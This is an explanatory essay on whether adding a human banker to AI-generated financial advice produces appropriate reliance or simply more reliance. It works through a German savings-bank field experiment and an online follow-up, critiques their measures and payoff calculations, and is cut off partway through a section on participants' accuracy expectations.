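# Human Involvement in AI-Generated Financial Advice: Appropriate Trust or More Reliance?

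## When following financial advice is appropriate

Financial advice is guidance about saving, borrowing or investing. Banks, brokers and independent planners provide it, and for most of its history people did all the work. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do part or all of it by estimating the risk of a loan or fund and turning that estimate into a recommendation. Some firms show the recommendation directly to the customer. Others put an employee between the system and the customer, which regulators often favour because they expect a person to catch the system's mistakes. How well customers fare also depends on how they use the advice, which an adviser's presence may influence.

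### From the AI system to the customer

AI-only advice is a recommendation that an AI system produces and the firm presents to the customer as AI-generated, with no human adviser involved. With hybrid advice, an AI system helps to produce the recommendation and a human adviser reviews, changes, explains or delivers it. Purely human advice uses no AI system. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), which reports a field experiment at a German savings bank, contrasts two American services. Wealthfront sells fully automated advice, while Vanguard Personal Advisor adds access to human experts.

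A bank may, for example, offer its customers a loan to invest in. An AI system uses the borrower's details to estimate the chance of default. An adviser reviews the estimate and either keeps the system's recommendation or overrides it with another. The customer then hears the result and decides whether to invest. This arrangement, where a person reviews an AI system's output and can change it before it takes effect, is usually called a human in the loop. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define the human in the loop by the power to override, but this definition doesn't specify how well the person uses that power. An adviser may accept the system's output without enough checking (automation bias), or may override it when it was right. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as the human alternative,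 can cause the second error, and customers can have it too.

Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports on a Gallup survey published in August 2026. Of the American adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 18% had used AI tools and 32% had gone to a professional adviser. Among all adults, 79% had at least some confidence in advisers' financial expertise, while no more than three in ten had at least some confidence in AI and only 3% had a great deal. The poll covered 5,075 people aged 21 and over, according to Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026).

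### Trust and reliance

Confidence ratings like these measure trust, which is an attitude. Reliance is behavior, and researchers measure it by whether, or how far, a customer's decision follows the recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Someone may use a source they distrust because they can't afford another.

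There is some evidence that trust in AI advice and reliance on it can differ. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026) reports that 41% of Canadian AI users turn to it for financial advice and that 73% act on what they get, while Gallup found that at most three in ten Canadian adults have even some confidence in it. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because people who already consult AI presumably trust it more than the average Canadian does. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) provides better evidence from an experiment in which participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of conversation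 changed how they split the money.

Reliance on advice can also change when the quality of the advice does not. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or stayed silent on some, picked at random. The advice was equally good in both versions. Participants who considered themselves financial experts accepted more of the advice when the AI was sometimes silent, while other participants tended to accept less.

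Trust can be rational or emotional. Rational trust, called cognitive trust in the research papers, is based on a judgement of the adviser's competence and honesty. Emotional trust is a feeling of security and comfort about relying on an adviser, regardless of how accurate the customer believes the adviser to be. Customers who learn that an adviser is often wrong should lower their rational trust, but their emotional trust may not change, so it matters which kind an adviser's presence raises.

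Customers cannot identify bad recommendations from rational trust alone, even when that trust is well founded. A customer who correctly believes that an adviser is right 70% of the time has the same reason to follow every one of the adviser's recommendations, and needs information about each case to pick out the bad ones.

### Two rates

Reliance is appropriate when customers follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Measuring it requires knowing how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice that customers would have done better to reject, and underreliance is rejecting right advice.

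The overall rate at which people follow advice does not show whether they follow the right advice and reject the wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a system that is right seven times in ten and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. If the person accepts the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person accepts all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, four decisions are correct. Someone who accepts seven in ten but cannot tell which are right would be correct 58% of the time on average.

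Now suppose customers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones slightly better than chance. The choice is binary (invest or do not), so rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing correctly. Of 100 recommendations, 70 are right, and customers follow 70% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. They follow 49 right recommendations and reject 12 wrong ones, which makes 61 correct decisions. If something about the way the firm presents the advice, such as a banker's name on it, raises both rates by 15 percentage points, customers make 67 correct decisions. The gap between the rates is still ten points, so they are no better at telling good advice from bad. They make more correct decisions because most of the extra advice they follow is right. If only 40 of the 100 recommendations were right, the same rise would lead to three fewer correct decisions.

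| Right recommendations per 100 | Rates of following (right / wrong) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% / 60% | 49 | 12 | 61 |
| 70 | 85% / 75% | 59.5 | 7.5 | 67 |
| 40 | 70% / 60% | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| 40 | 85% / 75% | 34 | 15 | 49 |

The general rule takes two lines. Write *a* for the accuracy of the advice (the share of recommendations that are right), *r* for the rate of following right advice and *w* for the rate of following wrong advice. The share of correct decisions is

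*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

If *r* and *w* both rise by the same amount *d*, the first term grows by *a* × *d* and the second shrinks by (1 − *a*) × *d*. The difference is *d* × (2*a* − 1), or in words:

change in correct decisions = change in reliance × (2 × accuracy − 1).

When advice is 70% accurate, the multiplier is 0.4, so 15 points of extra reliance yield six more correct decisions per hundred. At 40% accuracy, the multiplier is −0.2, and the same increase yields three fewer. At 50%, extra reliance makes no difference. This rule holds for any initial gap between the rates at which people follow correct and incorrect advice, as long as both rates change by the same amount. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same multiplier for a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all, but they consider only systems that do better than chance, so their analysis doesn't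 cover the case where extra reliance does harm.

A customer who followed all 100 recommendations from the 70% source would be correct 70 times, which is better than both 61 and 67. Customers' own judgement improves their results only when they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, and here they reject 12 wrong and 21 right. So a customer with little information about individual cases may do best by following everything, including the wrong advice. This is in tension with the definition of appropriate reliance, which describes an ideal and can be a poor guide for someone who cannot reach it.

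The rule also treats the two errors as equally costly, and in investing they rarely are. If following a wrong recommendation costs *L* and rejecting a right one costs *G*, break-even accuracy becomes *L* / (*L* + *G*). For a €100 loan that either repays with €10 interest or loses everything, break-even accuracy is 100/110, about 91%, for recommendations to invest. For recommendations to stay out, the costs are reversed and it is about 9%. An investor can therefore benefit from relying more on an adviser's warnings even if most of them prove needless, but relying more on the same adviser's recommendations to invest could be ruinous.

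A human reviewer can raise the number of correct decisions by increasing customers' reliance on the advice, as above, or by making the advice more accurate. If a reviewer corrected enough errors to bring the advice from 70% to 80% right, and customers still followed 70% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice, correct decisions would rise from 61 to 64. That is less than the six-decision gain from reliance alone, because customers who ignore much of the advice also miss much of the improvement. A firm that saw only its customers' results improve could not tell whether the cause was greater reliance or better advice.

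### What experiments measure

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a real experiment with a pattern like that of the worked example. In it, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were fairly priced or overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Three independent automotive experts had determined the correct answers. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, each with an explanation. This second group followed right advice more often than the first (77.4% versus 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). It still made more correct decisions overall (66.9% versus 61.8%).

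The fuller display mostly made people agree with the AI more often. Mishra and colleagues define "appropriate reliance" as the share of final decisions that were correct, and that share rose. But people did not get noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong, judging by how often they followed right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. The evidence that they followed right advice more often is stronger than the evidence that they rejected wrong advice less often. Only a quarter of the cases involved wrong advice, and on those cases alone the differences among the study's four groups could be due to chance. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time and people had shifted in the same way, they would have made about one fewer correct decision per hundred.

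Studies measure reliance in different ways. The simplest measure is agreement with the advice, but that includes every case in which the person would have made the same choice anyway. Many researchers therefore record a first answer, show the advice, and count how often people switch, or how far they move a numerical estimate (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines reliance as the chance of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. None of these measures alone shows whether the reliance was appropriate. To assess that, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes the cases where the user at first disagreed with the AI and splits them by whether the AI was right, which again gives the two rates.

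Advice can change a decision only when it disagrees with the person's own judgement. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake headlines. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The researchers used signal detection theory to measure separately how well people could tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accepted advice. They concluded that people were too poor at telling the two apart and also relied on the advice too little.

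In their data, the AI was right in 77% of all cases but, going by the shares they report, in only about 62% of the cases where it disagreed with the human. If an adviser's involvement changes minds mainly in disagreements, the lower figure is the right one for the break-even rule, and it reduces the multiplier from 0.54 to 0.24.

There is no settled test for when reliance is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three:

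- people accept advice more often than it is right;
- they accept wrong advice more often than right advice;
- wrong advice talks them out of correct answers more often than right advice talks them out of mistakes.

In the worked example, customers at first follow 67 of 100 recommendations from a source that is right 70 times, which is not excessive by the first test. After the rise they follow 82, which is excessive by that test, even though they now make more correct decisions. Neither rate is excessive by the second test. Berger and colleagues' participants would pass the third test, at 20% against 34%.

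Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the same lack of agreement. Ten counted every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, regardless of what the person had thought beforehand. Another ten looked only at cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. The other two sorted cases by whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not distinguish between people getting better at telling good advice from bad and people following advice more often. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers as participants. Most of the measures also assume that a task has one fixed right answer, which investment decisions seldom have.

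### When investment advice is right

Good advice can lose money. For example, a loan may pay enough interest to be a sensible investment despite a one-in-ten chance of default. There are at least three ways to judge whether a recommendation was right, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same advice.

Yang and colleagues judged recommendations by realised outcome, counting one as accurate if it favoured a loan that did not default or opposed one that did. Seven of the ten recommendations shown to customers met that test. The measure is objective, and customers care about outcomes. But the AI system recommended a loan whenever its expected payoff beat that of not investing, so a recommendation could be sound by the system's own rule and still count as an error. Luck also has a large effect in small samples. An adviser whose true accuracy is 70% will score from five to nine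 out of ten about 92% of the time. Larger samples help, but less than one might hope, because investments tend to fail together in a bad year. Wolczynski and colleagues note that advisers may not see how an investment turned out for months or years. To mimic this delay, they never told participants whether their own judgements or the AI's had been right.

Suitability can be judged on the day of the advice. It depends on the client's goals, income and other savings, when they will need the money and how much loss they can bear. A volatile share fund is poor advice for someone who needs the money for a house deposit next spring, even if the market then climbs 20%. Professional duties are closer to this standard than to the first. Fortune reports that certified financial planners in the United States are legally required to give the most fitting advice, and that AI tools are not. The CFP Board,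 which certifies those planners and so has a stake in the matter, argued in its notice of Morga (2026), *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance*, that AI cannot meet such a duty because it lacks a complete understanding of a person's finances, goals and circumstances. But suitability calls for judgement. Two competent advisers may disagree about a client, and several different portfolios may all be suitable, which blurs the division between right and wrong advice on which the two rates depend.

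The third yardstick compares the recommended option with an alternative the client could have had. If the alternative does at least as well in every possible outcome and better in some, economists say it dominates, and recommending the first option is wrong regardless of what happens later or how much risk the client likes. Consider two funds that hold exactly the same shares, one charging 1% a year and the other 0.1%. On €10,000, the more expensive fund costs about €90 more in the first year whether the market rises or falls. Recommending it to a 40-year-old saving for retirement is wrong at the time of the advice, even though a share fund may well suit that client and the client may make money.

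This last yardstick is the cleanest for an experiment on appropriate reliance, because researchers can know in advance which recommendations are wrong and luck cannot affect the count. But it cannot be used to judge choices such as how much of a client's savings to hold in shares or whether to repay a mortgage early, because each option does better in some futures and worse in others.

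## The savings bank experiment: AI advice with and without a banker

Lending €100 to a stranger is a choice of this kind. It earns more than keeping the cash if the borrower repays, but loses money if the borrower defaults. In autumn 2021, Yang and colleagues had customers of a large German savings bank make ten such choices, first alone and then with advice. Some customers knew that the advice came from an AI system, and others knew that a banker had also taken part. The bank was considering personal loans as a new investment product, and the researchers wanted to know whether involving a banker would change how customers used the advice.

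### Making the advice

The loans were real, from the American peer-to-peer lending platform LendingClub, and Yang and colleagues already knew which borrowers had repaid. The AI was a neural network, not a chatbot. The researchers trained it on just over a million past loans to predict default from seven facts, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. It predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of loans it had not seen. It also gave each loan one of seven risk ratings, from extremely low (under a 10% chance of default) to extremely high (90% or more).

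To produce the hybrid advice, 27 bankers from two branches each judged ten loans from a pool of 24, before and after seeing the AI's risk rating. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that bankers would not simply copy it. On average, about eleven bankers judged each loan, and the researchers used the most common final recommendation and the most common risk rating. They then picked ten loans at random for the customers and presented the hybrid advice as the work of one banker who had used the AI.

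They used the bankers' most frequent answer for two reasons. The bank insisted that everyone in a group get the same advice, in case customers compared notes. The most frequent answer is also the one a customer would be most likely to hear from a randomly chosen banker. That is true for each loan separately, but the most frequent answer leaves out the occasional mistakes individual bankers make, so the ten answers together are probably more consistent than any one banker's ten.

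The table lists the ten loans. The payoffs follow from the experiment's payment rule. Invested money grew at the loan's interest rate for the full term, or fell to zero if the loan defaulted. The numbers in brackets are risk ratings from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

| Loan | Rate and term | €100 invested became | AI-only advice | Hybrid advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.25%, 5 years | €231 | decline (6), wrong | decline (5), wrong |
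| 2 | 7.26%, 3 years | €123 | invest (2), right | invest (2), right |
| 3 | 5.32%, 3 years | €117 | invest (1), right | invest (1), right |
| 4 | 10.99%, 3 years | €137 | invest (3), right | invest (4), right |
| 5 | 9.99%, 3 years | €0 | invest (3), wrong | invest (5), wrong |
| 6 | 21.99%, 5 years | €0 | decline (6), right | decline (6), right |
| 7 | 15.41%, 5 years | €0 | decline (5), right | decline (5), right |
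| 8 | 19.99%, 3 years | €173 | invest (4), right | decline (5), wrong |
| 9 | 15.99%, 5 years | €210 | decline (5), wrong | invest (4), right |
| 10 | 7.69%, 3 years | €125 | invest (2), right | invest (5), right |

Each kind of advice was right on seven of the ten loans, though not the same seven. A customer who invested in every loan would have been right just as often, because seven of the ten borrowers repaid. The two kinds of advice gave the same recommendation and the same risk rating on only four loans (2, 3, 6 and 7).

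The hybrid advice also recommended loans 5 and 10, even though it rated them as high risk. On the AI's scale, a high rating meant a 60% to 80% chance of default, and no loan in the set paid enough to justify that risk. The bankers may have used the scale more loosely, or the most frequent rating and the most frequent recommendation may have come from different bankers.

### At the branches

Research assistants approached customers in the two branches between 4 October and 26 November 2021, and 137 took part. Each received €10, plus a separate €100 for every loan that they could invest or keep, so a decision on one loan didn't limit the next. They decided on all ten loans and rated the risk of each. Then they learned that they would get advice, and went through the ten loans again with it.

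The researchers promised to pay at least one in ten participants for one of their twenty decisions, drawn at random. Twenty people won, receiving €107.65 on average. Any single decision had about a 0.7% chance of paying out, and the money at stake was the researchers'. Participants therefore had a reason to choose carefully, but a weaker one than if they had been risking €100 of their own savings.

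The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups:

- the AI-only group, which received the AI's own advice under the AI's name;
- the hybrid group, which received the hybrid advice and knew that a banker had worked with an AI;
- the banker-label group, which received the same hybrid advice but heard only about the banker.

None of the groups received purely human advice. The researchers ruled out the reverse of the third group on ethical grounds. That would have been hybrid advice under the AI's name alone, which would have hidden that a banker had the final say. They dropped seven people who gave the same answer for every loan, which left 45, 42 and 43 customers in the three groups.

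No customer met the banker behind the advice. Customers read a description of the source, then saw the advice on a screen under a label such as "Your AI advisor". The experiment therefore measures the effect of knowing that a banker took part, and provides little evidence about the effect of talking to one.

### How much more customers followed the banker

Customers in the hybrid group followed the advice in their final decisions more often than those in the AI-only group, by an estimated 15.5 percentage points (standard error 4.6, 95% confidence interval about 6 to 25). Some effect is likely, but its size is quite uncertain because the comparison included 87 customers.

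That estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for each customer's first decision, age, attitude to risk and day of visit. A simpler comparison uses only the four loans on which both groups saw identical advice. Before the advice, 65.5% of the hybrid group's decisions and 68.9% of the AI-only group's matched the upcoming recommendation. After it, 79.2% of the hybrid group's decisions and 68.3% of the AI-only group's did. The advice therefore raised agreement by about 14 points when a banker was involved, but did not raise it when the AI advised alone.

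Customers' final risk ratings on the same four loans show the same pattern. They differed from the adviser's ratings by an average of 1.21 steps on the seven-step scale in the hybrid group and 1.52 steps in the AI-only group.

Yang and colleagues found no clear difference between the hybrid group and the banker-label group. The hybrid group followed the advice 5.4 points less often, with a standard error of 3.7. Customers may have preferred a banker without an AI by as much as 13 points, so the result does not show that the two were equally persuasive. But it makes it unlikely that the hybrid label led customers to follow the advice much more often. If customers had believed that a banker and an AI together make a better adviser than either alone, hiding the AI should have reduced reliance, and it apparently didn't.

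This evidence counts against the idea that customers believed specifically in the combination of banker and AI, but they could still have thought that a banker, with or without an AI, knows more about loans than a machine does. To test that, the researchers asked participants in a later online experiment how accurate they thought each adviser was.

The size of the main effect also depends on the analysis. An earlier report by the same researchers on the same 137 customers, in efl insights (2022), estimated the effect for the hybrid group at 0.179 with a standard error of 0.234, indistinguishable from no effect. The later paper uses a different scale, so only the ratio of the two numbers is comparable. In the earlier analysis, the banker-label group did follow the advice more than the AI-only group. The discrepancy probably arises partly because the earlier regression included all ten loans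 in the comparison, even those where the groups had received different advice.

More encouragingly, the 2022 report also found that customers in the hybrid group made more accurate final decisions than those in the AI-only group, though they did not clearly follow the advice more often. That could mean they were more selective about which advice to follow. The difference could also arise because the hybrid advice and the AI's advice were wrong about different loans, so customers who followed all the advice would make different errors in each group. The 2025 paper reports alignment, risk ratings and payoffs but not this measure of accuracy.

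### The comparison rests on right advice

The regression that produced the 15.5-point figure uses a separate baseline for each combination of loan and advice. Customers may find "invest, low risk" easier to accept than "invest, high risk", so without separate baselines a difference in the advice could be mistaken for an effect of the banker.

The precaution has a drawback, however. On loan 8, for example, the AI-only group saw a recommendation to invest and the hybrid group saw a recommendation to decline. Each group therefore has its own baseline for that loan, and any difference between the groups becomes part of the difference between their baselines. The same happens on all six loans where the recommendation or the risk rating differed. Those loans help to estimate the influence of things like age, but only loans 2, 3, 6 and 7 contribute directly to the comparison between a banker and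 an AI. When Yang and colleagues drop the other six, they get a similar estimate of 13.6 points.

The advice was right on all four of those loans. So the experiment provides decent evidence that a banker's involvement makes customers follow right advice more often, but this comparison doesn't show whether they also follow wrong advice more often. Judging whether their reliance is appropriate requires both rates, and neither the paper nor its online appendix reports the effect separately for right and wrong recommendations.

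If the advice is right seven times in ten, a 15.5-point rise in reliance on both right and wrong advice would mean about six more correct decisions per hundred. If only reliance on right advice had risen, the gain would have been about eleven. Reliance on wrong advice would have to rise by about 36 points to cancel that gain, which seems unlikely. So customers probably made more correct decisions, but they may have been no better at telling good advice from bad.

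The journal's page for Yang and colleagues lists data files that could be used to examine this further. Loans 1 and 5 would be the place to start, since both groups received the same wrong recommendation on them. The comparison would be imperfect because the AI advice rated loan 5 as low risk and the hybrid advice rated it as high risk, giving customers in the hybrid group a reason to hesitate that was unrelated to the banker.

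### Riskier and safer loans

The researchers then split the decisions by the adviser's risk rating. For loans rated above moderate risk, the hybrid group followed the advice 21.3 points more often than the AI-only group (standard error 6.0). For the other loans, the difference was 9.4 points (standard error 6.2), which could be due to chance. The claim that the effect occurs "especially" with risky investments is based on this comparison. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a banker's involvement matters most when customers feel uncertain.

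Only one of the two estimates is significant, but that is weak evidence that they differ. If the estimates were independent, the 11.9-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 8.6 points, for a *z* of 1.4, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Because the estimates come from the same customers, they are not independent, and a direct test of the difference could give somewhat stronger or weaker evidence.

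A more serious problem is that the split confounds risk with the advice given. The same adjustment as before removes every loan on which the two groups' advice differed, leaving loans 6 and 7 on the riskier side and loans 2 and 3 on the safer side. The advice was to decline both riskier loans and invest in both safer ones. Customers may rely on a banker when an investment is risky, or when the banker advises against it, whatever the risk. These four loans can't separate the two explanations, and the set included no loan that both advisers called high risk and recommended with the same rating.

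The difference matters in practice because relying more on warnings is much less dangerous than relying more on advice to invest. The experiment's best evidence on risky loans concerns only warnings.

The 2022 report differs slightly in that the riskier loans stand out more. The effect was largest among customers who had at first decided against a risky investment. Where the advice was also to decline, this would mean that the banker helped them stick to their decision. But the analysis also included risky loans that the hybrid advice recommended, and it does not separate these from the loans it advised against.

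### What customers earned

Yang and colleagues also report that payoffs after advice were 44.9% higher in the hybrid group than in the AI-only group. They obtained this figure from a regression on log(payoff + 1). Economists like logarithms of money because a small difference in logs is close to a percentage difference. The "+ 1" is there because zero has no logarithm, and a customer who invested in a defaulted loan got €0. The estimated difference was 0.371, with a standard error of 0.139, and

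*e*^0.371 − 1 = 0.449.

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, explain why readers should not interpret such a result as a percentage. A payoff that rises from €0 to €100 has no defined percentage increase. The formula still produces a number, but that number depends on the unit of measurement. The same change is log(101) − log(1), or about 4.6, in euros and log(10,001) − log(1), or about 9.2, in cents. More generally, whenever a treatment changes the share of outcomes that are zero, a researcher can get an effect of any size by choosing the unit. Chen and Roth re-estimated results from the *American Economic Review* that relied on a closely related formula. In half of the papers, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100%.

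The savings bank result is exposed to this problem because nearly all of it comes from avoided defaults. The estimate was 0.791 on the riskier loans and −0.014 on the safer ones. If the whole 0.371 reflects customers who kept €100 they would otherwise have lost, it corresponds to eight fewer total losses per hundred decisions. For the same outcomes, the researchers would have reported payoffs about 110% higher if they had counted in cents, and about 0.8% higher if they had counted in thousands of euros.

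Chen and Roth suggest, as one alternative, dividing the average difference in money by the baseline average. This can be roughly calculated for the four loans with identical advice. Following the advice saves €100 on each of loans 6 and 7, and earns €23 on loan 2 and €17 on loan 3. The banker's involvement increased reliance by 21.3 points on loans 6 and 7 and by 9.4 points on loans 2 and 3, so it was worth about €12 per loan. Based on the shares the paper reports, the AI-only group's initial decisions on these loans were worth about €90 on average, and its final decisions matched the advice about as often as its initial ones. The gain is therefore around 13%, which is still large for a change of adviser but much smaller than 45%.

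The gain is also on four loans where the advice was right. If customers had followed all ten hybrid recommendations, right and wrong, 15.5 points more often, they would have gained only about €1.70 per loan.

Surprisingly, customers' decisions across all ten loans and all three groups were worth more before the advice (€115.2 per loan) than after it (€110.8). Always following the hybrid advice would have averaged €111.2 per loan, and always following the AI's advice €107.5, both less than customers' decisions were worth before the advice. Investing in every loan would have averaged €111.6.

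This is because the errors were expensive. Both advisers warned customers off loan 1, which would have more than doubled their money, and each warned them off another loan that paid well (loan 9 for the AI, loan 8 for the hybrid advice). The logarithm makes these errors look small. It counts an avoided default as a gain of 4.6 and the missed profit on loan 1 as a loss of only 0.8, although the missed profit is larger in euros. The advice did make payoffs steadier, reducing their standard deviation from €54 to €48, and a cautious investor might well accept a slightly lower average for that.

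Ten loans are a small sample, and I would not conclude from them that the advice was bad.

The AI put the chance of default on loan 1 at between 80% and 90%, and if that borrower had defaulted, the advice could have raised payoffs. The fall in payoffs also doesn't contradict the finding that the hybrid group did better than the AI-only group. Yang and colleagues write that greater reliance on the hybrid advice led to higher material welfare, which is true relative to customers who had advice from an AI alone, but not relative to customers who had no advice.

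### What customers read about their adviser

The groups differed both in the presence of a banker and in the description of the advice's source that each customer read before the second round.

The AI-only group read that the AI was a deep neural network, built on more than 800,000 data points, which had identified 70% of the defaulting borrowers in a test. The hybrid group also read this, and was told that the banker could combine expertise with the AI's information to give a more accurate assessment and always made the final decision. This group was further assured that the banker's commission structure served the customer's financial interest, and that the banker "has no incentive to mislead you". The banker-label group read the same assurance about commission and a mention of the banker's experience, but no accuracy figure.

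Both groups with a banker therefore received an assurance of honesty that the AI-only group did not. Bank customers have good reason to care about commissions, so an explicit promise that the adviser gains nothing by misleading them could rationally increase their trust and make them more willing to follow the advice. Comparing the hybrid and banker-label groups can't rule out this explanation, because both received the promise.

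The researchers acknowledge the differences and say the wording partly reflected feedback from the bank. Their main reply is the online experiment, where the descriptions were nearly equal in length, the promise about commission was removed, and everyone saw identical advice with a stated accuracy of 70%. The effect there was 7.1 points (standard error 3.0), less than half the effect at the bank, although the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. So the banker's involvement probably has an effect of its own, and the descriptions may have added to it.

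### The authors' warning

Yang and colleagues caution against applying their results where the AI's predictions are unreliable, since customers may then rely too much on hybrid advice out of misplaced trust. They add that a human in the loop could itself encourage such overreliance, and that firms should keep monitoring the quality of the advice. They also expect that a banker's persuasion may matter more when the AI is less accurate, which is when extra reliance does the most damage.

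The HEC Paris press release, *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), omits the warning. It reports that customers who received hybrid advice achieved better financial returns, and quotes Yang as saying that a human in the loop "can be a strategic advantage". A bank can gain that advantage whether the advice is good or bad. A bank that reads only the release would learn that a banker makes advice more persuasive, but not that it should first check whether the advice is good enough to follow.

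Customers also made their choices a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few of them probably had much experience of asking an AI for advice, and the product was new to them. Someone who now consults a chatbot about money every week may need less reassurance from a banker. The online experiment, from summer 2024, still found an effect, though a smaller one. But its participants were younger than the bank's customers and had signed up to an online research platform, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the passage of time.

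## Emotional and rational trust as explanations

A customer might follow a banker more than an AI because they expect the banker's advice to be better, or because relying on a banker feels safer. Yang and colleagues conclude that feeling safer is the main reason. They draw on a 1980s theory of persuasion and their 2024 online experiment.

### Two routes to persuasion

By the 1970s, psychologists had run many experiments on persuasion but agreed on little. An expert speaker made a message more persuasive in some experiments, less persuasive in others and no different in others. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argued that a speaker's effect depends on elaboration, meaning how carefully the audience thinks about the message. On the central route, people weigh the arguments and change their minds if the arguments are good. On the peripheral route,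 they rely on a simple cue, such as who is speaking or how many arguments there are. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and most persuasion involves some of each.

How much people think depends on their motivation and ability. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a finance minister who proposes a tax reform. One citizen recalculates their taxes under the new system and consults a lawyer, while another supports the plan because they find the minister credible. Even a highly motivated person may have to rely on the minister's credibility if they can't follow the details.

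Customers should also rely more on cues when they are uncertain, for the same reason. A customer who can't tell from a borrower's income and interest rate whether a loan will default may find it easier to judge the adviser than the advice. Yang and colleagues therefore expected a banker to make the most difference when customers felt unsure. The theory doesn't strictly require this, because Petty and Cacioppo also assume that people think harder when being right matters more. A nervous investor might therefore study the loan more closely.

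Trust formed through the peripheral route can be rational as well as emotional, although Yang and colleagues come close to equating the central route with rational trust and the peripheral route with emotional trust. Petty and Cacioppo list expert sources among the peripheral cues, next to feelings. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* similarly describes two rules of thumb that people use when they don't think much, which are to believe experts and to agree with people they like. A customer who thinks "bankers know about loans" and looks no further is on the peripheral route, but their trust is rational in the sense that it rests on a belief about competence. So evidence that customers treat the banker as a cue doesn't by itself show that the cue works through their feelings.

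### What a banker might add

Yang and colleagues discuss several reasons why involving a banker could increase reliance:

- expected accuracy: customers think a banker improves the advice, perhaps by noticing what the AI misses;
- emotional trust: they feel more secure and comfortable relying on a person;
- shared responsibility: someone else will bear part of the blame if the investment fails;
- giving up autonomy: they are more willing to let a person decide for them;
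- social pressure: they find it awkward to go against a person's recommendation.

A banker could also put customers off. They may think that people add bias and inconsistency to a calculation, or suspect that the bank has brought in a banker to sell them something.

Research in medicine suggests another belief that would lead people to favour humans. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes a proposal by Longoni and colleagues that patients prefer doctors partly because they expect algorithms to overlook what is unique about them. This belief concerns the quality of the advice, so it would count as rational trust. It fits the savings bank poorly, because the advice there was meant for a typical customer and the bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI. Customers may still have held the belief, and it could well be correct for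 a full financial plan.

Social pressure was probably weak in both experiments. Customers at the bank never met the banker, and the online participants read that the researchers had already interviewed their banker.

### The online experiment

Yang and colleagues recruited 100 German speakers through the online research platform Prolific between 30 July and 2 August 2024. They analysed data from 87, with 44 in an AI-only group and 43 in a hybrid group. Participants judged the same ten loans as the bank's customers had, in the same order, before and after advice. One of each participant's twenty decisions counted towards a bonus, but the sums were small. The stake for each loan was 75 pence, and even the most profitable loan would have turned that into £1.73.

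Both groups saw the hybrid advice from the field experiment and read that it was correct in about 70% of cases. The AI-only group also read that the recommendations came "exclusively from one machine", which was untrue because bankers had made the final recommendations. The researchers had ruled out such a label at the bank, but used it online for a cleaner comparison, in which only the description of the adviser differed between the groups.

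Final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time in the hybrid group and 65% in the AI-only group, a difference that would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Adjusting for participants' first decisions and other characteristics gives a clearer difference of 7.1 percentage points (standard error 3.0). The researchers excluded ten people who could not correctly name their adviser at the end, seven of them from the AI-only group. This is a weakness because excluding people for something they did after learning who their adviser was can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

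The experiment could also have shown whether a banker increases overreliance. Both groups received the same wrong recommendations on loans 1, 5 and 8, so the researchers could have compared how often each group followed them, but the published estimates combine right and wrong advice or split the loans by risk.

Yang and colleagues split participants by how unsure they had been of their first decisions. The banker's effect was 10.6 points among the more unsure (standard error 4.3) and 2.0 points among the rest (standard error 4.0). The researchers had predicted this pattern, but a difference that large between the two halves would occur by chance about one time in seven.

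### What participants expected

Before learning which adviser they would get, participants estimated how often each kind would be right. The averages were 65.25% for a banker alone, 69% for an AI and 76.25% for a banker using an AI.

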